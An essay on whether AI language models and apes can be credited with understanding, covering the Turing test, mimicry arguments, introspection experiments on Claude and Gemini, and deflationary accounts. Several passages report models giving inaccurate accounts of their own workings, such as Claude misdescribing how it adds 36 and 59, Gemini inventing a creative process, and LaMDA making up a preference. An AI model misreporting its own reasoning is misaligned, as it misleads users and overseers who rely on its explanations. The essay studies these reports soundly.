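In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a version with a barrier. Some apes had learned at close range that they could see through it, while others had found it opaque. All then watched a film in which an actor went behind the barrier and someone else moved an object while he was there. The apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to look towards the place where the actor had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there, but the other apes did not. People who think apes can read minds take this as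 evidence that apes use their own experience to work out what someone else can see. Henley and Povinelli have answered experiments of this kind by writing out the ape's supposed reasoning line by line and deleting every line that mentions seeing. They argue that the remaining lines, which refer only to objects, positions and movements, still predict where the ape will look.

The same deletion would work on many descriptions of people. Psychologists test whether children can think about false beliefs by asking where a character will look for an object that was moved while she was away. Children usually pass between the ages of four and six. A rule that people search where they last faced an object would also give the right answer, but few psychologists conclude from this that a six-year-old has no concept of belief. A child of that age can also say that the character *thinks* the object is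 still where she left it, which an ape cannot do.

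## Whether the same inference extends to machines

A language model can say where the character thinks the object is and explain why she is wrong. We rely most on such answers and explanations when we judge whether another adult understands something. Language models can give them despite having nothing like our bodies, whereas chimpanzees, whose bodies and brains are much like ours, cannot tell us what they think. If this evidence is good enough for people, it can seem inconsistent to reject it for machines.

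### The equal-standards argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. We credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do.
2. Some AI models say and do the same kinds of thing.
3. No other difference between people and these models bears on whether they understand.
4. So we should credit these models with understanding too.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an early version of this argument. He proposed an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine,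 and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. He wrote that instead of arguing about this forever, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing expected Jefferson to accept a test by conversation rather than doubt that other people have minds. Examiners already use such a test, the oral exam or viva voce, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, an examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson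 would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992) imagines a lifelong pen-pal whom we have never met. We would not need to see him to conclude that he had a mind. If a machine could write the same letters, Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it is a machine, since neither the pen-pal's appearance nor his biology affected our judgement. He treats having a mind, thinking and having knowledge as the same thing for this purpose, so he would presumably apply the argument to understanding too.

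The lifetime matters for step 2 because Harnad sees no scientific interest in fooling some judges for five minutes. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary user has no particular reason to look for a model's weaknesses, while an expert may search for them. This helps explain why people disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. Step 2 is also easier to grant for a single subject than for a whole mind. A model might answer every question about inheritance law that a hostile expert can invent and still do badly at something else.

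Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he did not claim that a machine that passed his test would really think. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Rapaport therefore reads the test as a description of how we come to *take* something to be intelligent. Grzankowski and colleagues use the argument to support the view that, by default, we should ascribe a mind to anything that appears to have one, unless we have a special reason to think that the appearance is misleading. Such a reason would be a counterexample to step 3.

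The pen-pal story makes step 3 look easier than it is. I may not think about biology when I read a stranger's letters, but I assume that a human being wrote them, and I have met many human beings who understand what they write. If I find out that a machine wrote the letters, I can no longer rely on that experience, so I have less reason to treat the same words as signs of understanding. Harnad could reply that I know about those human beings only from their behaviour, so my experience of them is just more behavioural evidence. Whether the reply works depends on which facts about human beings I was relying on, and whether those facts are relevant to understanding.

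### Shared biology and upbringing

Mill's argument relied on similar bodies as well as similar behaviour. Babic and Wilson question whether AI systems have bodies at all. One model can run on many computers at once, which makes it more like a musical score than an animal. Its hardware is spread across many processors, and we have no prior reason to associate any of them with consciousness, whereas we do for parts of the brain. They also consider the term "neural network" misleading. Training adjusts a network's weights using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and they think nothing in the brain resembles this. Putting the model in a robot would not help either, since no part of a robot's body has a known connection with experience.

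These differences remove one reason to ascribe a mind to a model, but they aren't a reason to deny it one. Grzankowski and colleagues think that having skin or a circulatory system is irrelevant, at least in principle. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, reach a similar conclusion by considering aliens. They assume that species capable of complex planning, communication and cooperation have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky, much as if Earth were at the exact centre of the universe. So if an alien gets out of a spaceship and greets us, we should assume it is conscious unless we find specific grounds for doubt.

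*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a companion draft by the same two philosophers, adds that these species probably differ substantially in what they are made of. If some of the differently built ones are conscious, consciousness doesn't require a biology like ours. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block have argued against this kind of flexibility. Nobody has observed any of these species, so the argument depends heavily on an estimate of how many there are. Still, the argument makes it harder to insist that consciousness requires human biology without saying what biology contributes.

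The case for disregarding biology is stronger for understanding than for consciousness. If understanding long division is an ability, or a way of organising information, it has no obvious connection with living cells. Anyone who thinks there is a connection has to explain what cells provide that other materials could not.

Children learn words over years, among people and objects, while a language model learns most of what it knows from text. Babic and Wilson add that humans and other animals evolved in conditions in which natural selection plausibly favoured consciousness, whereas engineers design AI systems to behave like conscious humans. In their view, the evolutionary history that people and animals share is part of what makes the similarities between them relevant.

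Harnad draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, and "can no more read minds than we can". It produced minds anyway, so he guesses that building a machine that can do everything we do would have to produce a mind too. But animals had to find food, avoid predators and raise young, whereas the first stage of a language model's training tests only how well it predicts text. His argument therefore gives limited support for attributing a mind to a system that can do only some of what we do.

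### What a pen-pal cannot do

Harnad himself thinks that exchanging letters is not a sufficient test. A pen-pal that was only a computer could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter, or even that there was one. He proposes a Total Turing Test, in which the machine must also be able to do everything we can do with objects, such as recognise, sort and handle them. He thinks this would also connect its words with the things they refer to. Harnad (1991), in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, had already said that we all use some form of Turing test on one another in practice. The difficulty is deciding how much a candidate must be able to do.

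We have more evidence of a mind when we meet someone face to face. I can watch a colleague hesitate over a clause, see her point to the relevant page, and notice a week later that she has acted on what she read. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, but reply that having less evidence of a mind doesn't count as evidence against one. If a hidden correspondent seems rational, well informed and interested in the conversation, they think we should accept that it has a mind until we learn otherwise. We already do this with authors we know only from their books, although we also know that those authors were human.

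The gap has narrowed since 1992. A vision-language model can usually name the colour of a flower in a photograph. This would not satisfy Harnad, who warned that attaching the latest sensors to a computer isn't enough to give its symbols meaning. How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the model is supposed to understand. Someone who has never handled a flower lacks something relevant to understanding flowers, but it is hard to see why that would limit their understanding of prime numbers.

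Adding more behaviour will not satisfy every critic, though. Babic and Wilson quote Harnad's admission that no Turing test can guarantee a mind, and that we could explain a machine's success without assuming it has one. They also object that engineers could design the additional behaviour just as they designed the conversation.

### Training on human text

Many harmless hoverflies have black and yellow stripes like those of wasps. Hoverflies evolved the stripes because they deter birds that avoid wasps. So although the stripes are a good sign that a wasp can sting, anyone who knows how hoverflies got them needs other evidence before concluding that a hoverfly can sting.

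Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar argument about AI. They call a system a "consciousness mimic" when its designers make it resemble a conscious being in order to produce a reaction in an audience. Language models largely fit this description, since training makes their output resemble human writing and users respond to the resemblance. Although a friendly greeting from a person is a sign of a conscious being, the same greeting from a robot built to produce it gives us no reason to suppose that the robot feels friendly, because the design already explains the greeting.

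This is how they can treat an alien and a robot differently even if both behave with equal sophistication. They reject the principle that we should give both the same tests and draw the same conclusions from the same results, which is close to the equal-standards argument. They think that how something came to exist affects what its behaviour is evidence for, and that we should by default be sceptical or uncertain about whether a mimic is conscious, without denying that it is.

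The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a related worry in 2023, often called the gaming problem. A system that learns from human behaviour can pass behavioural tests for sentience while working very differently from any sentient creature. Babic and Wilson give an example about trustworthiness. Early reasoning models were so wordy that people distrusted them. Before the release of OpenAI's o3 model, testers found that the system used a "yap score" to keep its answers from running too long. Concise, measured answers might be a sign that a person is trustworthy, but o3's were the result of a setting that somebody had adjusted.

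We can express the objection in terms of probability. To find out how far a piece of behaviour should change our opinion, we compare how likely it is if the state is present with how likely it is if the state is absent:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if the state is present) / P(behaviour if the state is absent)

As an invented example, suppose children say "that hurts" on 90% of the occasions when something hurts and on 3% of the occasions when nothing does. The remark then multiplies the odds that a child is in pain by 30. If a model trained on human text would produce the same words 90% of the time whether or not it felt anything, the remark multiplies the odds by 1, so it is not evidence for or against pain.

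Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a way around this in 2017. Developers would keep an AI system away from the internet and from information about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies or life after death. A system isolated in this way could not have copied its answers, even if they were fluent. Babic and Wilson reply that references to consciousness are too common in human language for anyone to remove them. Even a question about whether the machine conceives of itself as more than its physical self contains three words that, in their view, already imply consciousness. They seem to overstate this point about "physical", because they rely on a philosophers' definition that a model would be unlikely to learn from ordinary uses of the word. But a training set that left out emotions, colours, music, psychology and most literature would probably be too small to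 produce a fluent model. Even if someone built one, something other than consciousness might explain its fluency.

### Why the objection is weaker for problem-solving

Harnad compares building a machine that passes his test with building one that can fly. Flying is an ability, so a machine that imitates every aspect of a plane's flight is flying, whatever its designers wanted it to resemble. Likewise, a system that can "imitate" correct long division on numbers it has never seen can do long division. Pain is different because a system could imitate every sign of it without settling whether the system feels anything.

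A model's training on human text is a strong reason not to take its statements about feelings at face value, but a weaker reason to discount its solutions to problems as evidence of understanding. A model with no grasp of number theory could easily write "I love number theory", but it would rarely produce a correct new proof. When an AI model solved the unit distance problem in 2026, it couldn't have copied the solution, because nobody had written one. Resembling human text also isn't enough for success, because a model that only imitated people would imitate their mistakes. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models trained to give right answers are less pure mimics than models trained only to resemble human text.

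The objection still applies to some apparent signs of understanding. Phrases such as "I see what you mean" are common in human conversation, so a model will produce them whether or not it has followed the argument. The same is true of answers to standard exam questions if the questions and answers were in the training text. To avoid this problem, a tester needs to check whether the model regularly succeeds on questions whose answers it could not have picked up from people.

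Even if an AI model regularly succeeds on such questions, part of the dispute remains open. On an ability-based account, its success is direct evidence of understanding. On a model-based account, its success suggests that something inside the AI model makes it possible, but we can't tell whether this resembles what happens in a person. If understanding requires experience, the training objection applies in full, because the solutions would also have to be evidence of experience.

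### What a failed inference shows

Babic and Wilson examine four ways of arguing that something other than oneself is conscious: by analogy, by inference to the best explanation, by a Turing test, and by applying a scientific theory of consciousness. They think that the first two plausibly work for people and some animals, but that none of the four works for current AI systems. The scientific theories fail for AI, in their view, because all the evidence for them comes from humans and other animals. A pattern of processing that accompanies consciousness in a brain might produce it only in combination with neurons.

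Babic and Wilson think that we cannot establish whether today's AI systems are conscious, and probably won't be able to for their successors either, for two reasons. First, the argument from analogy starts from our own case, and it would be a mistake to assume that only things like us can be conscious. Second, the inference to the best explanation is only as good as its data, which can't include anything the system itself might observe by introspection. If a system did have introspective access to its own experience, that would outweigh any outside argument that it had no experience.

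Much less of this pessimism carries over to understanding. Babic and Wilson explain a chatbot's conversation by saying that the chatbot is a statistical model trained on a massive amount of text to mimic human dialogue, and that people tend to see minds in things that talk. They see no need to add consciousness to this explanation. The ability to do long division isn't an extra in this way, because the trained model either can or cannot do it. Regular failure on new problems is evidence that a model lacks the ability, though it may have failed for some other reason, whereas being unable to tell whether a model feels anything is not evidence about its feelings either way.

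### Models' reports about themselves

The argument from analogy begins with introspection. I can't look inside a language model as I look into my own mind, but I can ask it what it finds when it introspects. If its answers were reliable, they might supply the evidence I can't get by looking.

The training objection applies here too. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, describes a "credibility trap". Whether developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, to claim that it is, or to express uncertainty, its reports may only show what they trained it to say, so no choice of training makes the reports trustworthy. The reports can also be unstable. Udell and Schwitzgebel noted in 2021 that AI systems would answer yes both when asked whether they were sentient and when asked whether they were *not* sentient.

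Petruzella nevertheless thinks that we are inconsistent. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and rely on what they say about history or law, but dismiss most of what they say about their inner states. The exception is that researchers take a model seriously when it says it is unsure of an answer. Petruzella suspects that we dismiss reports of experience for convenience, because accepting them might create moral obligations. A more principled explanation is that researchers can check whether a model is right less often when it says it is unsure, but have no comparable check on a report of experience. If understanding is an ability, they can also check a model's claim to understand a contract.

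Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose two conditions for calling a model's self-report introspective. The report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process must link that state or mechanism to the report. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-line poem about elephants, then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm. The model could not have read anything aloud, so the description was inaccurate. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it most probably imitated how people talk about writing, and so fails the causal condition as well.

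Their second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next token. The model has no direct access to this setting and cannot learn it from the training text, because it can differ from one conversation to the next. Gemini 1.0 Pro at first usually denied having a temperature. When the researchers set the temperature low and told the model in the prompt that it had one, the model estimated that it was "relatively low" because its answers had been consistent and focused. With a high setting, the same prompt produced a rambling and inaccurate answer. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, presumably without conscious experience, because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the estimate. But anyone who read the same text could have made the same estimate, so this is introspection only in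 the sense in which I might learn that I am tired by noticing that I keep misspelling words.

### Adding 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59 and the method it uses. To identify that method, they built a more readable approximation of the model's internal calculation, traced which parts influenced which others, and checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

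They found that the model works on the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates the answer at about 92. Another works out that the last digit must be 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later parts of the calculation combine the two results to get the correct answer, 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, its answer described using the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. The model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, while it learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more probable. Nothing in this process required the model's explanation to match the method it used.

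The model's report fails Comșa and Shanahan's first condition because it doesn't accurately describe what happened, but this doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. The answer is right, and the explanation would be useful to a child learning to add. On an ability-based account, both count in the model's favour. On a model-based account, it matters whether combining a rough estimate with a rule about last digits is the right sort of process. That depends on how well the process works for other numbers and how it connects with the rest of what the model knows about arithmetic. The participants in Maier's two-cord experiment also solved a problem and then gave a plausible but wrong account of how they did it, and nobody concluded that they had failed to understand the solution. But anyone who uses a model's explanation to find out *how* it reached an answer may be badly misled.

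### Detecting injected concepts

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether Claude models can ever report their internal states correctly. He sets stricter conditions than Comșa and Shanahan. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must also influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. This condition would rule out the temperature example. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state before it says so. A model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" just because it is biased towards that word would not meet this last condition.

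In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity in response to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a vector that roughly represents the word's meaning. He told the model that he might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected an "injected thought" while he added the vector to its activity. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected something before it mentioned the word, and then identify the concept correctly.

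Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials over 50 randomly chosen words when Lindsey injected the vector at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did similarly well and other models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. He found no increase in yes answers.

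The result depended heavily on what Lindsey asked. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept. Training also mattered, since models that had been through only the first stage often claimed to detect injections when there were none and did no better than chance overall. Even successful reports may contain invented details. After Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness or shouting and added that it was "overly intense", but the experiment gives no reason to believe that detail.

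In another experiment, Lindsey made the model appear to have answered "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. It usually replied that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before the answer, it often replied that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect. So the model apparently uses a record of its earlier activity to decide whether an answer was its own, which is closer to introspection than rereading the text. The invented reason, though, is more like what Gemini wrote about its elephants.

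Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state before reporting it. He suggests that a simpler mechanism may detect when internal activity differs from what the context would normally produce. In a later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in the assistant role it had learned in later training, so they attribute most of the ability to that training. They also found that no single simple bias in the model's activity could explain this ability.

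In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what it was. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier in their responses than right ones. Lindsey had seen a similar pattern in a version of Opus 4 trained to refuse fewer requests, which named "apple" and "elephant" most often when it falsely claimed to detect a thought. At least in the open-source models, detecting a change may therefore be separate from identifying it.

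Such an ability would not replace introspection in the argument from analogy. That argument depends on a person being able to tell that they understand long division and that this understanding produces their answers. A model that occasionally detects an artificial disturbance has done neither, and in the addition example the model was wrong about what produced its answer. Asking a model how a contract would apply to an unusual case is still a better test of whether it understands the contract than asking it directly.

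## Accounts on which "understanding" names no hidden inner state

On a deflationary account of understanding, once a model has correctly handled enough unusual cases involving a contract, there is nothing more to find out about whether it understands the contract. Philosophers have reached this position through several arguments, which can lead to different conclusions about whether the same model understands.

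### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known defence of an ability-based account in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagined a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. Ryle called this a category mistake, because the university is the way everything the visitor has seen is organised, not another building. He thought people make a similar mistake when they watch someone argue, calculate and correct errors, and then ask where the intelligence is.

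Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose that playing chess with understanding meant first consulting the right rules in one's head and then moving a piece. People can also consult rules badly, for instance by picking an irrelevant one, so the consulting would need an earlier act of consulting to make it intelligent, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the understanding lies in how someone plays and not in something that happens before each move. But the regress only arises for inner steps that themselves require understanding. A mechanism that turns one pattern of activity into another doesn't require any, so the argument need not rule out a model-based account.

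Ryle held that one good move does not show understanding. If a drunk chess player makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan, spectators will put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would probably not repeat it in the same position, and if he can't explain what it achieved. These are all facts about what he does or would do. On Ryle's account, a model that reads one indemnity clause correctly likewise understands such clauses only if it would also read them correctly when the wording, the parties and the sums changed. If it can handle any such clause that a competent lawyer can, it understands them, whatever it is made of. Critics object that an enormous table of stored answers might do as well without understanding anything.

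Wittgenstein also compared "understands" with "can" and "is able to", but he did not offer a theory of understanding. He wrote that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. So to find out what "understand" means, we should describe when people say it, when they withdraw it and what they use it to do. On this approach, whether a model understands depends partly on how people use the word, which can change. But a model doesn't understand just because enough people say it does, since using the word also includes withdrawing it when it turns out not to fit.

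### Understanding as a useful interpretation

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever furthers its aims. Most people play against a chess program this way. They expect it to save its queen, though they couldn't calculate what its circuits will do.

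For Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. He still held that beliefs are real patterns, which an observer can miss. He imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman tells her husband on the phone that he can bring his boss to dinner but should pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by an immense calculation, and if they have no concept of belief, they will be baffled that the listener didn't need to do that calculation.

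The strategy isn't always useful. We could say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the room and believes it is already there, but this wouldn't tell us anything we didn't know.

On Dennett's account, we can credit a model with understanding to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree and will differ from one subject to another. Suppose an editor asks a model to call the tenant "the Occupier" throughout a lease. If the model merely replaces one word with another, it will also rename the Landlord and Tenant Act. If the editor assumes that it understood the request, she will predict that it leaves the Act's name alone, changes "tenancy" only where the sense requires it, and perhaps asks about a clause that mentions a previous tenant. She has reason to credit the model with understanding if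 these predictions come true, but not if it renames the Act, as simple word replacement would predict.

### "In any falsifiable sense"

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) answers the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics" by claiming that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". His evidence came from conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that predated ChatGPT. When he told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", it correctly said that the bottle had broken. When he said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it said that the violin had broken. The two sentences have the same grammar, so getting both right requires some information about which objects are fragile.

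He did not take all of LaMDA's answers at face value. One answer was that it preferred Crete to an invented Lambda Island because Crete was bigger and more interesting. He called this bullshitting, since a system that has never been anywhere has no favourite island. But its training had rewarded sensible and specific answers, so it had to make up a preference and keep its answers consistent.

A philosopher might grant all this and still say that LaMDA was only manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas replies that this objection is hard to argue with to the extent that it is unfalsifiable. Understanding of a concept can be superficial or subtle, abstract or tied to physical skills, emotional or not, and he sees no point along these scales at which fake understanding becomes real. He suggests that we should probably retire the idea of "fake understanding" until somebody can tell it apart from real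 understanding.

The argument is strongest against someone who says that a model lacks real understanding but can't name any possible observation that would count for or against this. Even then, it shows only that the claim isn't scientific, and the opposite claim would be no more testable. The argument is much weaker against critics who say what they think is missing, because conversation isn't the only way to test a claim about a model. If a critic says that LaMDA had memorised sentences about violins and bowling balls, someone with access to the training text can look for them. If a critic says that nothing inside the model distinguishes fragile objects from sturdy ones, researchers can examine its internal activity. Both claims are falsifiable, so the argument supports understanding in "any falsifiable sense" only if that phrase means the senses that a conversation can test.

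### When is it useful to say that a model understands?

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, present the most detailed argument for treating the question as one about usefulness. It draws on Dennett and on the pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty, and has four steps:

1. Critics say that language models lack "real" understanding, but seldom explain what real understanding is.
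2. Anyone who tries to explain it ends up describing mental states that nobody can observe from outside, in people or in machines.
3. We ascribe these states to other people because doing so helps us to predict what they will do and to achieve our goals.
4. So instead of asking whether models really understand, we should ask when it is useful to say that they do.

Step 1 is fair to some critics. Many rely on John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rule books, and van Dijk and colleagues complain that the story depends on an unexplained idea of real understanding. But a word can have meaning without a definition, since people could tell gold from brass long before chemists could define gold. Some critics are also specific. Shanahan (2022), whom van Dijk and colleagues list among the critics, describes in *Talking About Large Language Models* what a man named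 Bob can do when his friend Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob knows who is asking and what she wants to know. He can look for himself, consult a book, or debate the answer with other people. A simple question-answering program gives the same answer, Burundi, without being able to do any of this.

Step 2 relies on the point that people outside Searle's room would notice no difference if a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the man. That is true, but the speaker would notice a difference, and so would anyone who opened the door. There can be a fact about something even if we can't observe it directly. Nobody has seen the Earth's core, but geologists infer what it is like from how earthquake waves pass through the planet, and some of their past theories about it were wrong.

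Van Dijk and colleagues also call these states inaccessible "in principle", but that is plausible only for experience. Earlier in the paper, they criticise the view that language models merely echo statistics, and cite studies in which researchers extracted grammatical structure, board-game positions and relations between colours from models' internal activity. If researchers can find these representations, then on a model-based account understanding isn't hidden in principle.

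The example for step 3 is a person running towards a bus stop. If we assume that she wants to catch the bus, her behaviour makes sense and we can predict that she will wave to the driver, which is a good reason to ascribe that desire to her. But a false belief can also be useful. Navigators, for example, can still find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The runner's case is more convincing because we have a good explanation of why the prediction works, namely that she does want to catch the bus.

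Their idea of usefulness is also broader than Dennett's, because it covers social goals as well as prediction and explanation. They suggest that a chatbot that impersonates a dead relative could have pragmatic value by consoling someone, although they don't advocate such uses. But if a widower is comforted by the thought that a chatbot understands his grief, his comfort gives him a reason to go on thinking it without being evidence about the chatbot. A usefulness account can avoid this problem by counting only success in predicting and explaining behaviour, but it then becomes much the same as Dennett's.

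With that restriction, step 4 gives sensible advice. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that talk of what a model "knows" or "confuses" helps users to phrase requests, explain errors and judge how far to rely on an answer. Engineers trying to land a Mars rover, by contrast, do better with a physical model. But van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists might still refuse to ascribe mental states to AI models, because scientists also want theories that are simple, cover a wide range of cases and fit findings from other fields. Neuroscientists, for instance, link mental states to brain activity, and a model's artificial neurons are at best loosely analogous to biological ones.

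Van Dijk and colleagues treat this as a difference in what two communities value, but it could equally be a reason for everyone to reconsider. If scientists found that a model's good answers about drug interactions came from a shortcut that fails for rare drugs, a pharmacist would want to know, even if assuming that the model understands drug interactions had predicted its answers well so far. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to such research, and they say in a footnote that they aren't telling anyone to ascribe mental states to models. Their argument explains why people ascribe them and why this can be reasonable, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to find out.

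### Can submarines swim?

In 1984 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant a question as whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't use "swim" for vessels, while Russian speakers use the same verb for fish, swimmers and ships, yet both can agree on how submarines move. If "understand" is like "swim", two people could know everything about a model and still disagree about whether it understands, and they could end the disagreement by choosing a definition.

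The comparison fits part of the dispute but misleads in two ways. First, engineers know how a submarine moves, but nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large language model. People who disagree about whether a model understands may therefore disagree about what it will do or how it works, and no definition would settle that. Second, the word "understand" affects how people act in a way that "swim" does not. People don't decide to board a submarine because they are told it swims, but a manager who is told that a model understands contracts may stop checking its work.

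David Chalmers proposed a test in 2011 for separating the verbal part of a dispute from the rest. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. William James had described an example a century earlier, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", they all agree that he is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that he is never behind it, so they have nothing left to dispute.

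Suppose Ana says a model understands contract law and Ben denies it. They can no longer use the words "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend", or ask whether the model knows what a contract "really means". They can instead use the four-part framework to ask about the model's abilities, inner models, causal history and experience.

They might first disagree about how often the model would correctly apply an unusual clause, and whether it would still do so if someone reworded the clause. This is a factual disagreement they can test. They might also disagree about whether something inside the model tracks who owes what to whom, and whether altering it would change the model's answers as expected. This is factual too, but takes much more work to investigate.

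A disagreement about causal history is different. Ana and Ben probably agree that the model learned about contracts mostly from text and has never signed one. If Ben thinks a model with this history will fail when a contract depends on something rarely written down, they can test that prediction about its abilities. If he expects no difference in what the model does or how it works, but won't use the word "understanding" for anything with that history, they disagree about the word.

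They may also disagree about whether the model experiences anything when it processes a contract. They can state this disagreement without the word "understand", so it isn't a dispute about that word, but no available test would settle it. Chalmers allowed that some concepts are so basic that we can't restate disputes about them in other terms, and consciousness is a plausible example.

Some philosophers would say this last question is confused as well. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as ours but completely inscrutable. Following Wittgenstein, he thinks it is a mistake to say that such an entity might or might not be conscious and that we would never know, because words like "conscious" have no application to something we couldn't even begin to interact with. For the AI systems we do interact with, he hopes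 for an informed consensus on how to talk about them, based on our experience of them and on research into how they work. He thinks there would then be nothing more to discover. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the model feels anything will reply that a whole society could agree and still be wrong. So this disagreement survives the test too, even if the two sides can't agree on whether it is about facts or language.

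If Ana and Ben agreed on all four matters and still argued about whether the model understands contract law, their dispute would be verbal. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who agree on every fact about the two systems that predict a fall, are in roughly this position. Ana and Ben could still have a practical reason to argue if a regulation required someone who understands a contract to approve it, because they would have to decide whether a model could count. More facts about the model would help, but they would also need to know the regulation's purpose.

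### Shanahan's changing warnings

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has long studied which mental words suit language models. In 2022, he saw no harm in saying that a phone "thinks" we are in the car park, because nobody takes the remark seriously enough to try reasoning with the phone. But he worried that people would take such talk about language models literally. He argued that knowing "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't amount to knowing that "twinkle twinkle little" is true, because the phrase makes no claim. Likewise, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

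Many readers took Shanahan to mean that language models are nothing but next-word predictors and so can't have beliefs. He rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), saying that he is asking when a word is appropriate, not what a model is in some deep metaphysical sense. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which only assigns probabilities to tokens. A chatbot built on that model at least does something, but a simple one can't check whether a pot across the room is full of water and report back. For Shanahan, talk of belief ordinarily applies in situations like this. There is less need for caution as developers add vision, web searches and tools, and less still if the system controls a robot.

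He later said more about the word "understand" in a talk in London in May 2026. ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) includes a rough translated transcript. He described asking a model to format a bibliography the way he preferred. He told it to put "AI" in braces every time to keep the letters capitalized, and it did. He found it hard not to say that the model had understood the correction, as one would say of a good intern.

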